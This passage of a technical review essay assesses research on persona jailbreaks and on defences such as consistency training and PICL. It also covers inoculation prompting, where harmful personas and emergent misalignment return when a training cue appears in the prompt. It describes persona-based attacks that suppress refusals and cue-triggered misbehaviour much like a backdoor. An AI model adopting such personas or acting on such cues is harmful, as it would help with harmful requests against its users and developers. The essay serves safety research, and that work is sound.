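The numbers for individual personas are also imprecise, because each identity percentage rests on six answers. A model that adopted a persona 39% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no adoption in six answers. The overall result for BCT is much more certain. At 32 facts, none of the 264 answers across the 44 personas showed adoption, which would be unlikely if the true average were much above 1%. But the ten-point gap in identity adoption between AttCT and ACT on harmful personas could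 easily be noise, since it comes from 144 answers for each method.

The main text gives the model as Gemma 3 27B, but the appendix and its results table give Gemma 2 27B, compressed to four bits per weight. Gemma 2 seems more likely because the appendix is more specific. The difference matters most for ACT, which Irpan and colleagues found far more effective against jailbreaks on Gemma 2 27B than on Gemma 3 27B. Either way, the persona results come from only one model.

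The appendix also lists 16 facts for each persona but describes drawing 32 without replacement, which is impossible. Perhaps some personas had more facts, or the longer prompts repeated them. The discrepancy makes it hard to say how many facts a persona requires, but it doesn't affect the comparison between methods given the same prompts.

A more serious problem is that the facts could include the person's name. The first identity question asks the model for its name, so a model could answer it by copying from the prompt without working out who the facts describe. Some of the 93% may therefore come from copying, and BCT may have succeeded partly by teaching the model not to copy. The alignment scores are better evidence of a persona, because the facts don't contain the answers to the questions about values.

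Even those scores don't show whether a model would help with a harmful request, because the two questions ask for opinions and the experiment didn't measure attack success. Li and colleagues' steered "conscientious cooperator" showed that a model with an agreeable character isn't necessarily safe. Testing the trained models on harmful requests placed after the facts would show whether they help.

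### What happened to the harmless personas

BCT removed the benign personas as thoroughly as the harmful ones. The alignment score for benign personas stayed high, but a model that ignored the biographical facts would get the same score, so it doesn't show that BCT preserves the distinction between harmful and benign personas, as Gautam and colleagues claim. AttCT was more selective, since it left benign personas in place about half the time and raised the alignment score for harmful ones from 11 to 49, which is still far from safe.

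Whether the loss matters depends on the product. If a user pastes in notes about Marie Curie and asks the assistant its name, it should probably answer as the assistant. But a history teacher who builds a Curie character for a class would want it to answer as Curie. The experiment doesn't cover explicit requests to play a harmless character, so BCT might have left that ability intact.

It also doesn't show whether the trained model can still use biographical facts for other purposes. If a vegetarian user mentions their birthplace, diet and family and then asks what to cook for dinner, a model trained to answer as though the facts were absent might suggest steak. The models in Gupta and colleagues' tests similarly lost the benefit of correct hints. Questions that can only be answered from the facts would be easy to add to the test.

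MLPCT's result on benign personas is harder to interpret. The alignment score for all 20 fell from an average of 90 without training to exactly 60 with it. Gautam and colleagues say in their blog post that the model lost its ability to engage constructively with biographical context. That might be true, but the scores come from two questions about power, which are a poor measure of that ability.

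The scores for harmful personas make this explanation less convincing, because MLPCT scored exactly 100 on all 24. A model that ignored the facts would give the same answers for both groups of personas and should get the same scores. So either MLPCT left the model sensitive to the facts in some way that identity adoption did not capture, or the scoring differed between the two groups. Gautam and colleagues describe MLPCT's scores as constant however many facts the prompt contained. If that includes prompts with no facts, where the two groups should be indistinguishable, the scoring is the more likely cause.

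ACT shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It completely suppressed four benign personas (Darwin, Marie Antoinette, Pythagoras and Rosa Parks), which scored only 60 to 80 on alignment. The other 16 benign personas averaged almost 98, and the three harmful personas that ACT completely suppressed scored 98 or more. Reading the answers would probably show whether the fault lies in the models or the scoring. Until someone does, the drop from 90 to 60 is a reason to investigate MLPCT but not good evidence that MLPCT damages harmless behaviour.

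### Facts placed after the question

In these tests the facts came before the question. Gautam and colleagues list putting the question first among the failures that "resist all current consistency methods". Their evidence is indirect, because they tested this on models from a separate experiment on what the paper calls frustration. Those models had been trained to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting their answers, and hadn't been trained on persona facts.

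The test used Gemma 3 27B, ten facts per prompt and five personas: Mao, Hitler, Osama bin Laden, the serial killer Ted Bundy and Genghis Khan. These are the average alignment scores, with a control trained on ordinary instructions:

| Training | Facts before the question | Facts after the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary instructions | 55.2 | 67.8 |
| BCT on frustration | 62.5 | 48.0 |
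| ACT on frustration | 56.3 | 77.2 |
| AttCT on frustration | 55.0 | 76.4 |
| MLPCT on frustration | 52.2 | 80.8 |

Facts placed after the question did less harm to the untrained model than facts placed before it. BCT reversed this. It raised the average by about 10 points when the facts came first, with the Hitler persona accounting for two-thirds of the gain. When the facts came last, all five personas got worse and the average fell by about 30 points. The internal methods had little effect in either position.

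Gautam and colleagues suggest that BCT taught the model to respond cooperatively to a user's pressure, and that facts placed last look like an instruction to play a role. They don't test this explanation. Control training on ordinary instructions also lowered the score, by 10 points, so about a third of the drop may come from fine-tuning in general. The share was larger for the Hitler persona, whose score fell from 84.8 to 50.6 with the control training and to 45.6 with BCT.

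An earlier account of the same frustration experiment conflicts with these figures. Shah, a co-author of the paper, reported in a blog post that BCT raised the average from 52.5 to 60.7 when the facts came first and made no significant difference when they came last. A 30-point drop would be hard to miss in a test of about 125 answers. The researchers may have repeated or changed the evaluation after the blog post, but the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

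ACT, MLPCT and AttCT would probably have trouble even if a developer trained with the facts placed last, because a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. The model processes the question exactly as it would without the facts, so the clean and wrapped states are identical there and the loss on those tokens is zero. Only tokens after the facts, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, can differ. Gautam and colleagues make the same argument about attacks that insert text at the start of the model's answer, and Irpan and colleagues found that ACT was less effective when the added text came after the request.

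BCT doesn't have this limitation, because it trains on the answer, which comes after both the question and the facts. The 30-point drop therefore shows only that BCT training on frustration doesn't prepare a model for facts placed last, not that BCT can't handle them. The missing experiment would use BCT to train a model on one figure's facts in both positions, then test it on other figures with new questions. Each training run would take only 12 minutes.

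## Tying answers under a persona to answers without one

BCT removed every persona in Gautam and colleagues' test, including harmless ones such as Marie Curie. *Disentangling Intent from Role* proposes persona-invariant consistency learning (PICL), which has a narrower aim. It is meant to let a persona change how the model talks but not whether it helps with a harmful request. The researchers trained two small open models this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and cut attack success under unfamiliar personas to about 5% in both. Most of the reduction came from parts of PICL's training other than the consistency term.

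### Why a refusal should not depend on the role

PICL rests on what the paper calls the structural separation hypothesis. For any harmful request q and any persona p,

π_θ(safe answer | p, q) ≈ π_θ(safe answer | q)

The model should be about as likely to respond safely with a persona as without one. A lay summary of *Disentangling Intent from Role* compares the ideal model to a responsible person, who would refuse to help with a crime however someone framed the request.

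Despite its name, the hypothesis is an ideal for how a model ought to behave. The paper concludes that its experiments support the hypothesis, but low attack success can only show that a model can come close to the ideal, not that the ideal is right.

Current models are a long way from it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the same two models with activation steering. Steering Llama towards a compliant persona almost eliminated its refusals. Removing that persona's direction from the activations restored them to nearly the normal level, while removing a random direction had no effect. The pattern in Qwen was similar but weaker. Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a signal to refuse, and that the persona controls whether they act on it. If so, a defence only has to stop the persona from blocking refusals, without teaching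 the model which requests are harmful. That might explain why fairly light fine-tuning can work.

Requiring a model to behave the same with and without a persona is stricter than safety requires, because some personas make a model more careful. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. A model that met the requirement exactly would lose this benefit. A rule that allowed personas to make the model more cautious but never less would keep it.

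The hypothesis also assumes that the request alone shows whether it is harmful. A hospital that sets up a pharmacist persona for its staff may want answers about dangerous doses that a general assistant would reasonably withhold from a stranger. The formula covers only requests already labelled harmful, so this judgement has to be made when the data is labelled. In these experiments, most of the labels came from WildGuard, an automatic classifier that was also used to judge the answers in the tests.

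### How much the answer depends on the persona

The paper measures dependence on the persona with conditional mutual information, I(Y;P|q), where Y is the answer, P is the persona and q is the request. Let n_p(y) be the probability of answer y under persona p, and let m(y) be the average of these probabilities over all personas. Then

I(Y;P|q) = E_p [ KL( n_p ‖ m ) ]

Here E_p is the average over personas. If every persona gives the same answers with the same probabilities, each n_p equals m and the mutual information is zero.

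Training can't easily minimise this quantity directly, because computing m would mean averaging over every persona the model could play. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe a standard way round the problem. It introduces a reference distribution ρ that doesn't depend on the persona, such as the model's answers when the prompt contains no persona. For each answer,

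ln( n_p / m ) = ln( n_p / ρ ) − ln( m / ρ )

Now average both sides over answers and personas. The left side becomes the mutual information. The first term on the right becomes the average KL divergence from the personas' answers to the reference. The last term becomes KL(m ‖ ρ), because the average of all the n_p is m. This gives

I(Y;P|q) = E_p [ KL( n_p ‖ ρ ) ] − KL( m ‖ ρ ) ≤ E_p [ KL( n_p ‖ ρ ) ]

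The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

Suppose there are two equally likely personas, one of which refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the other 10%. The reference refuses 99% of the time. The personas' average is 50%, so the first persona's divergence from the average is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

By symmetry the second persona's divergence is the same, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. For the bound, compare each persona with the reference instead:

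0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 3.82 nats

The average is 1.98 nats, more than five times the mutual information. The difference of 1.61 nats is KL(m ‖ ρ), which measures how far the personas' average refusal rate (50%) is from the reference's (99%).

That difference makes the bound loose but also useful for safety. If both personas refused only 10% of the time, the mutual information would be zero even though the model was dangerous in both roles. The bound would still be 3.82 nats, and reducing it would require more refusals.

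Neither quantity separates safety from style. Suppose both personas always refuse, but one always sounds like a pirate and the other like a lawyer. The answer then always reveals the persona, so the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is higher than in the first example, even though this model is safe. To reduce the bound to zero, a model would have to refuse in the same words in every role, which is more than the hypothesis requires.

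### Training the opposite direction

PICL doesn't minimise this bound. Its consistency term puts the two distributions the other way round:

L_PIC(θ) = E_{p,q} [ KL( sg[ π_θ(· | q) ] ‖ π_θ(· | p, q) ) ]

The persona-free answers come first, inside the stop-gradient sg, and the answers under the persona come second. The researchers switched to this order to avoid a single stock refusal.

For example, suppose the reference splits its refusals equally between two wordings, while the model under a persona uses one of them 99% of the time. The direction in the bound gives a penalty of 0.64 nats, and would give only 0.69 if the second wording disappeared. PICL's direction gives a penalty of 1.61 nats, which grows without limit as the second wording becomes rarer, so it penalizes a loss of variety more heavily.

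However, the derivation no longer applies when the divergence is taken in PICL's direction. Suppose 99 of 100 personas refuse 99% of the time, as the reference does, and the last refuses 10% of the time. The mutual information is 0.035 nats, but the average divergence in PICL's direction is only 0.022, so it can't be an upper bound on the mutual information. PICL's direction also gives the dangerous persona a smaller penalty, 2.22 nats compared with 3.82 in the opposite direction.

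Even so, both divergences are zero only when the two sets of answers match, and Pinsker's inequality gives a looser guarantee for either one. If the divergence for a given persona and request is d nats, the refusal rate can differ from the reference by at most √(d/2). A divergence of 0.01 nats would allow a difference of about 7 percentage points. But the mutual-information argument only motivates PICL's consistency term. It doesn't prove that minimising the term limits dependence on the persona as the bound describes.

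Unlike PICL, the on-policy method of Han and colleagues trains the direction that the bound covers. The two methods also differ in other ways, so comparing the papers wouldn't show which direction works better.

### The full loss

PICL combines three losses:

L(θ) = L_DPO + α L_SFT + λ L_PIC

The researchers set α to 0.1 and λ to 1. The first term is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a safe answer y_w and a harmful answer y_l to the same prompt x:

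L_DPO(θ) = −E [ ln σ( β ln( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a copy of the model from before training, and β is 0.1. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 10 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 10, z becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13.

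The training includes DPO to teach the model which answers are safe, which consistency alone can't do. DPO matters most for requests that the model sometimes complies with even without a persona.

The second term, L_SFT, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with a loss of the same form as BCT's. It is meant to prevent over-refusal and loss of general ability. The examples are everyday instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a random third of them, another model rewrote the answer in the voice of a persona, so that the trained model would not learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm. The jailbreak training for Gemini had no examples of this kind, and the trained Gemini refused many harmless requests that looked like attacks.

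The stop-gradient in the third term prevents the training from closing the gap by making the persona-free answers worse. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, show why this is a real danger with a symmetric penalty. If R₁ and R₂ are the error rates on two versions of a prompt, the gradient of a penalty on their variance is proportional to

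(R₁ − R₂)(∇R₁ − ∇R₂)

Suppose R₁ is 2% without a persona and R₂ is 60% with one. The first factor is negative, so a training step that reduces the penalty tends to raise R₁ and lower R₂. Treating R₁ as a constant removes the part of the step that raises R₁.

As written, PICL's formula computes the reference from the model's current parameters rather than a frozen copy, so the other two losses can still change the reference during training. The reference seems to have become safer. On four sets of harmful prompts without an added persona, some of which were jailbreaks, average attack success fell from 24.4% to 11.5% in Qwen and from 10.2% to 3.6% in Llama.

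PICL's consistency term closely resembles BCT's loss and has the same KL direction. BCT trains on an answer the model generated, while PICL compares probabilities over possible next tokens, apparently only the 100 most likely at each step. This gives PICL more information per example.

The 35,000 training examples were 10,000 DPO pairs with personas, 10,000 DPO pairs without them and 15,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The persona pairs used 100 personas that had each drawn harmful answers at least 60% of the time. The researchers trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices for about one pass through the data, which took three hours on four consumer graphics cards.

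### How much the consistency term adds

The test personas came from an automated search. The researchers combined them with harmful requests from seven collections and measured over-refusal on five collections of harmless requests. These are the averages:

| Training | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
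| DPO | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| DPO and fine-tuning | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Full PICL | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

PICL had the lowest attack success in both models. Three existing defences that the researchers tried on Qwen left it between 21.7% and 34.0%.

The fourth row is the most important comparison because it includes everything in PICL except the consistency term. DPO and fine-tuning together reduced attack success to 9.9% in Qwen and 7.2% in Llama. Adding the consistency term lowered it by another 4.5 points in Qwen and 2.0 in Llama, about 8% of the total reduction in each case. The term prevented 45% of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen without it, and 27% of those that succeeded against Llama.

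These gains were uneven. In Qwen, the largest was on XSTest-contrast, a set of 200 unsafe requests, where attack success fell from 12.5% to 1.5%. In Llama, two-thirds of the gain came from DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts gathered from real users, and results got slightly worse on two of the seven collections. The averages weight every collection equally, though one has 100 requests and another has 1,405. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so the 2-point gain in Llama is weak evidence on its own.

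The comparison shows only what the consistency term adds to the other two losses. The losses probably overlap, since DPO also trains the model to refuse under personas, so whichever is added last will appear to contribute little. BCT greatly reduced attack success on Gemini without DPO or a separate set of helpful examples. Testing PICL without DPO would show how much the consistency term can achieve without it, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

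Given the hypothesis, the consistency term can also be judged by how much a persona raises attack success on the same requests. The paper doesn't calculate this, but its tables allow it for three collections (HarmBench, WildGuardTest and DAN). Before training, personas raised attack success by an average of 26.7 points in Qwen and 17.0 in Llama. After DPO and fine-tuning, the increases were 4.0 points in Qwen and 6.4 in Llama. With the consistency term added, they were 2.0 and 3.9.

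By this measure the term does what its name promises, removing roughly 40% to 50% of the remaining dependence on the persona. Most of what is left in Llama is on DAN, where adding a persona still raises attack success from 3.2% to 13.3%. (The starting figure for Qwen is uncertain, because the paper gives its HarmBench rate without a persona as 12.5% in one table and 2.8% in another.)

### Personas found on a different model

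The search for test personas used Qwen3-Max, a larger model, rather than the models trained with PICL, and it started from different characters than the training personas did. The test is therefore a reasonable check of whether PICL carries over to unfamiliar characters, but it is much weaker evidence of whether PICL protects against an attacker who searches for personas that work on the defended model.

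Other results in the paper suggest that a persona that works well on one model can be much less effective on another. The same kind of search, run directly on the untrained Llama, found personas with an average attack success rate of 54.7% on the seven collections, compared with 30.2% for those found on Qwen3-Max. For Qwen2.5-7B, a relative of Qwen3-Max, the figures were 66.7% and 60.1%. The searches started from different characters, which may account for some of the gap in Llama.

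*Disentangling Intent from Role* describes its framework as self-play that alternates, over several rounds, between searching for personas and training against them. But the reported training is about one pass through one dataset, and the paper gives no attack success rate for a new search against a model already trained with PICL. Such a search would take about five hours on the same graphics cards.

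Han and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defended model. Fixed attacks succeeded against their three undefended models 32% to 38% of the time, while attackers trained against those models succeeded 97% of the time on average. Against models trained with BCT, fixed attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT under adapted attacks. Average attack success is 5% in the results section, an implied 13% in the abstract, and 87% in the introduction, where the Defence success rate was probably mislabelled as attack success.

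PICL's 5% could rise by a similar amount or much more. The tests also used the same prompt layout as the training, with a labelled persona followed by a labelled question. They don't cover characters that emerge from biographical facts or activation steering.

### Harmless requests, general ability and role-play

The extra safety from the consistency term did not come from refusing more harmless requests. In Qwen, the term lowered average over-refusal from 11.4% to 9.1%, mainly because the model refused 16 of the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench instead of 25. In Llama, average over-refusal changed by less than one percentage point.

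Full PICL still made both models refuse more harmless requests than before training. Refusals rose by about four percentage points in Qwen and five in Llama, which ended up refusing a third of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. On harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, Llama's refusals rose from 12.9% to 21.9%. The paper doesn't mention adding personas to any of these requests, so these results don't measure how often a trained model would refuse a harmless question in character.

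General ability changed little in Llama, whose average score on tests of instruction following, science and broad knowledge went from 60.1% to 60.0%. Qwen's fell from 65.0% to 62.9%. Most of Qwen's drop came from a set of school science questions, on which accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.3%. The paper calls the effect negligible, which seems to understate the drop on that test. But the consistency term probably wasn't responsible, since Qwen's accuracy on those questions fell almost as much with DPO alone or fine-tuning alone.

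For role-play, the researchers used CharacterEval, which scores a model on how well it portrays a character and holds a conversation:

| Measure | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |
| Conversational ability | 3.645 | 3.631 | 3.463 | 3.434 |
| Attractiveness of the role-play | 3.054 | 3.054 | 2.860 | 2.815 |

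Qwen's scores barely moved. Llama's fell on 11 of the 12 component measures, by at most 0.12. This is better evidence of preserved role-play than Gautam and colleagues have for BCT, because they didn't test it on explicit requests to play a character.

CharacterEval is in Chinese, however, while the main sources of PICL's training data are in English, so any damage to role-play might be greater in English. The scores also come from ordinary role-play, so they don't measure whether a model playing a pirate still sounds like one when it refuses a harmful request. The hypothesis is compatible with a refusal in the pirate's voice, but the consistency term rewards the model for refusing exactly as it would without the persona.

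## A harmful persona that returns with its training cue

A fine-tuned model can answer ordinary questions safely and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembles the bad examples in its training data, which is called conditional misalignment. Several defences against emergent misalignment (the broad harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause) still allow harmful answers when the prompt contains such a cue. Gautam and colleagues tried to repair one of these defences, inoculation prompting, with BCT.

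### Naming the trait during fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting adds a short instruction to the training prompts, asking for the trait the developer doesn't want the model to learn. The training answers stay the same, and the developer drops the instruction once training ends. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at about the same time, each in a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

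Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning produced both habits. When every training prompt also stated that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Fine-tuning pushes up the raw score of each token in the training answer, and the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training changes the model's general behaviour much less.

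Two of their results support this explanation. A placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of flawed code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. And after they had taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, telling the model that it was Bob worked as an inoculation against Spanish. (The equivalent test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.)

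Adding one sentence to the training prompts that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment) that models learned from three datasets, which contained insecure code, cheating on tasks, and eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the sentence in the prompt.

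Wichers and colleagues tested the method on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They found that instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. Changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction about sycophancy made that instruction much less effective.

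### The persona behind the inoculation prompt

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation on a persona. It used the data from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all asked for answers in an unusual format, which became a cue. When a prompt used that format and asked for a name, the models in the earlier paper claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

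Dubiński and colleagues trained ten new models on the same data with an added inoculation prompt, a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested in the unusual format without this prompt, four models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. Inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of later tests. With the prompt restored, the other nine claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

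The same prompt produced no such claims in models fine-tuned without inoculation, so it doesn't bring out the persona by itself. Reduced learning therefore can't fully explain how inoculation works, because the inoculated models had learned the persona thoroughly and attached it to the prompt.

Harmful answers changed much less than claims about identity. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% after inoculation, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored.

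Other prompts also brought the persona back, including some that told the model not to adopt unexpected characters. A request to be funny while role-playing brought back the Hitler persona in some inoculated models, but this example is weaker than it looks because the request also raised the persona's rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never been inoculated. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person from the twentieth century, the persona returned only under that prompt and close paraphrases of it.

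Tan and colleagues had already noticed that system prompts could still draw out inoculated traits, which is why they distinguish inoculation from unlearning. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to follow instructions asking for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, in which the prompts that inoculated best were the strongest cues for the behaviour after training, so a developer who picks the most effective inoculation prompt may also be picking the strongest cue.

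### Other remedies that leave a cue

Dubiński and colleagues also found this pattern when they mixed helpful conversations into the insecure-code data, when they fine-tuned on helpful conversations afterwards, and when they used a version of the data in which the user wants vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as a class. They asked each of the eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a cue. The cue was a system prompt with an instruction to answer inside a Python string in the first two cases, and a note about preparing class materials in the third.

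| Treatment | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Legitimate purpose in the request | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Legitimate purpose in the request | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |

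Dilution was the least effective at removing the behaviour. Even with 90% insecure code, both models stayed below the limits in the third column, so a developer who ran only the standard questions would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Training on helpful conversations afterwards almost worked. Across three training runs of 800 answers each, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400. The rate was higher with the cue than without it, but this is a far smaller problem than the one that remains after dilution.

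In the original insecure-code experiment, giving an innocent reason for the code largely prevented broad misalignment. This still holds for GPT-4o, but the legitimate-purpose result shows that in GPT-4.1, some of the misalignment appeared only when the innocent reason was present.

A cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 8.7%, 1.4% and 4.3% of the time. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were less confined to the topic, and it gave some to the standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

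Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere and by teaching it habits tied to features of the training prompts. Both effects are present before any remedy is applied. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on plain questions and 65% of the time on questions that resembled coding tasks. The remedies mostly reduce the general shift.

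Testing for the remaining part requires guessing the cue. This is manageable for someone who knows the bad examples were Python code, but much harder when a few bad examples have entered a large dataset unnoticed.

### Training closer to Anthropic's

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training its Claude models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. They tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure gives little evidence of what happens when the prompt returns.

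Their model also learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning first, unlike the models in the experiments above. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by fine-tuning models on false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's false answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

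To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from Qwen3-32B. The rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning, 6.3% when it had reasoned but the researchers deleted the reasoning text before training, and 3.1% when they kept that text in the training data. Most of the improvement therefore occurred without training on the reasoning text, and may have come from the answers or from the empty reasoning tags left in the data.

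### Training the cue away with BCT

Gautam and colleagues started from the fact that an inoculated model gives good answers without the inoculation prompt and bad ones with it. The prompt is therefore a wrapper, and BCT can train the model to keep giving its clean-prompt answer when the wrapper is added. The developer wrote this cue, so they can train on it directly without having to search for it.

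The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and three datasets of harmful advice on extreme sports, finance and medicine. An appendix also lists insecure code, but the reported results cover only these three datasets. For each combination, they fine-tuned the model on the harmful advice with an inoculation prompt in every example. They then sampled about 200 of its answers to questions without the prompt, added the prompt to the same questions, and fine-tuned the model for one epoch to give the saved answers.

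They asked the models the eight standard questions, sampled five answers to each, and measured the share that were misaligned. On extreme sports, inoculation had brought the rate close to zero without the prompt, but restoring the prompt raised it to between 28.9% and 40.4%, depending on the model. After BCT, the rate was near zero with the prompt as well, a reduction of 96% to 100%.

The more informative test used 17 system prompts that were not in the BCT training data. Some were generic, including a few that openly invited bad behaviour. Others paraphrased the inoculation prompt, or suggested a persona without stating the harmful trait. These are the rates after BCT, averaged over the three models:

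| Cue | In BCT training? | Extreme sports | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inoculation prompt | Yes | near 0% | at most 2% | at most 2% |
| Paraphrases | No | at most 3% | at most 4% | at most 2% |
| Indirect persona prompts | No | at most 3% | at most 4% | at most 2% |
| Generic prompts | No | no limit given | at most 4%, with one exception | at most 2%, with one exception |

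The exception was the strongest generic prompt, which in effect told the model to be malicious. Gautam and colleagues don't give its rate in the text, but they call it a notable residual and describe the repair as "partial in the worst case".

Further fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because an extra epoch on 200 ordinary instructions only partly reduced the effect of the inoculation prompt. But Gautam and colleagues report no control trained on the same saved answers without the inoculation prompt, so practice on the questions may explain part of the benefit, as in their experiment with biographical facts. They also don't say which questions the 200 answers came from, so those questions may overlap with the eight used for testing.

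The repair held up more consistently across the 17 new prompts when the researchers did not filter the saved answers. In the filtered version, they removed any answer that scored below 50 for alignment or coherence, which left about 126 of the 200. Most of the discarded answers were probably mediocre or muddled rather than misaligned, since the inoculated models gave few misaligned answers without the prompt.

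### How much the low rates can show

Five samples for each of eight questions would give 40 answers per rate. If none of the 40 were misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. A caption for the 17-prompt test gives 160 answers for each prompt and model, which would lower that limit to about 2%. Averaging over three models can also hide a high rate in one of them, since an average of 3% could mean 9% in one model and none in the other two.

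Variation between training runs may be a bigger problem. In Dubiński and colleagues' persona experiment, the same role-play prompt elicited the Hitler persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. Gautam and colleagues report no repeated runs, so another run of the same repair could leave different cues able to trigger the persona.

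Seventeen prompts are also a small sample of what a user might type. If one in ten prompts of these kinds still restored the harmful behaviour, there would be about a 17% chance that none of 17 randomly chosen prompts did so (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The prompts tested were not chosen at random, and all of them were system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the topic and format of the harmful advice could also be cues. A question about finance or sport would be an obvious test for these models, but none of the eight standard questions deals directly with sports or medicine.

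The repaired models may also have kept the narrow behavior they were trained on. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the inoculation prompt. If an inoculated model still gives dangerous climbing advice in response to an ordinary request, BCT has nothing to correct, because it trains the model toward its answer to the clean prompt, and that answer is already dangerous. Gautam and colleagues don't report how the repaired models answered questions about the subject of their training data.

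### Removed, or harder to bring back

BCT's loss falls to the same value whether the model has lost the harmful persona or has only stopped connecting it with the inoculation prompt. The persona appeared less often under paraphrases and indirect prompts, which shows that BCT broke more than the link to one exact phrase. But it did not appear less often under the strongest generic prompt, and BCT took little training, so complete removal is less likely. On the present evidence, BCT reduced the set of cues that bring the persona back.

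Even the exception is ambiguous, because an ordinary instruction-tuned model might also misbehave when told to be malicious. If the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, gives misaligned answers to the same prompt just as often, the exception is not evidence of a leftover persona.

A stronger test would run the same automated search on the original, inoculated and repaired models, looking for system prompts that cause misalignment. If the search took as much effort on the repaired model as on the original, that would be good evidence that BCT had removed the persona. If it found such prompts almost as easily on the repaired model as on the inoculated one, BCT would have done little more than stop the 17 prompts from eliciting the persona. The search should also vary the topic and format of the questions, and cover several training runs.

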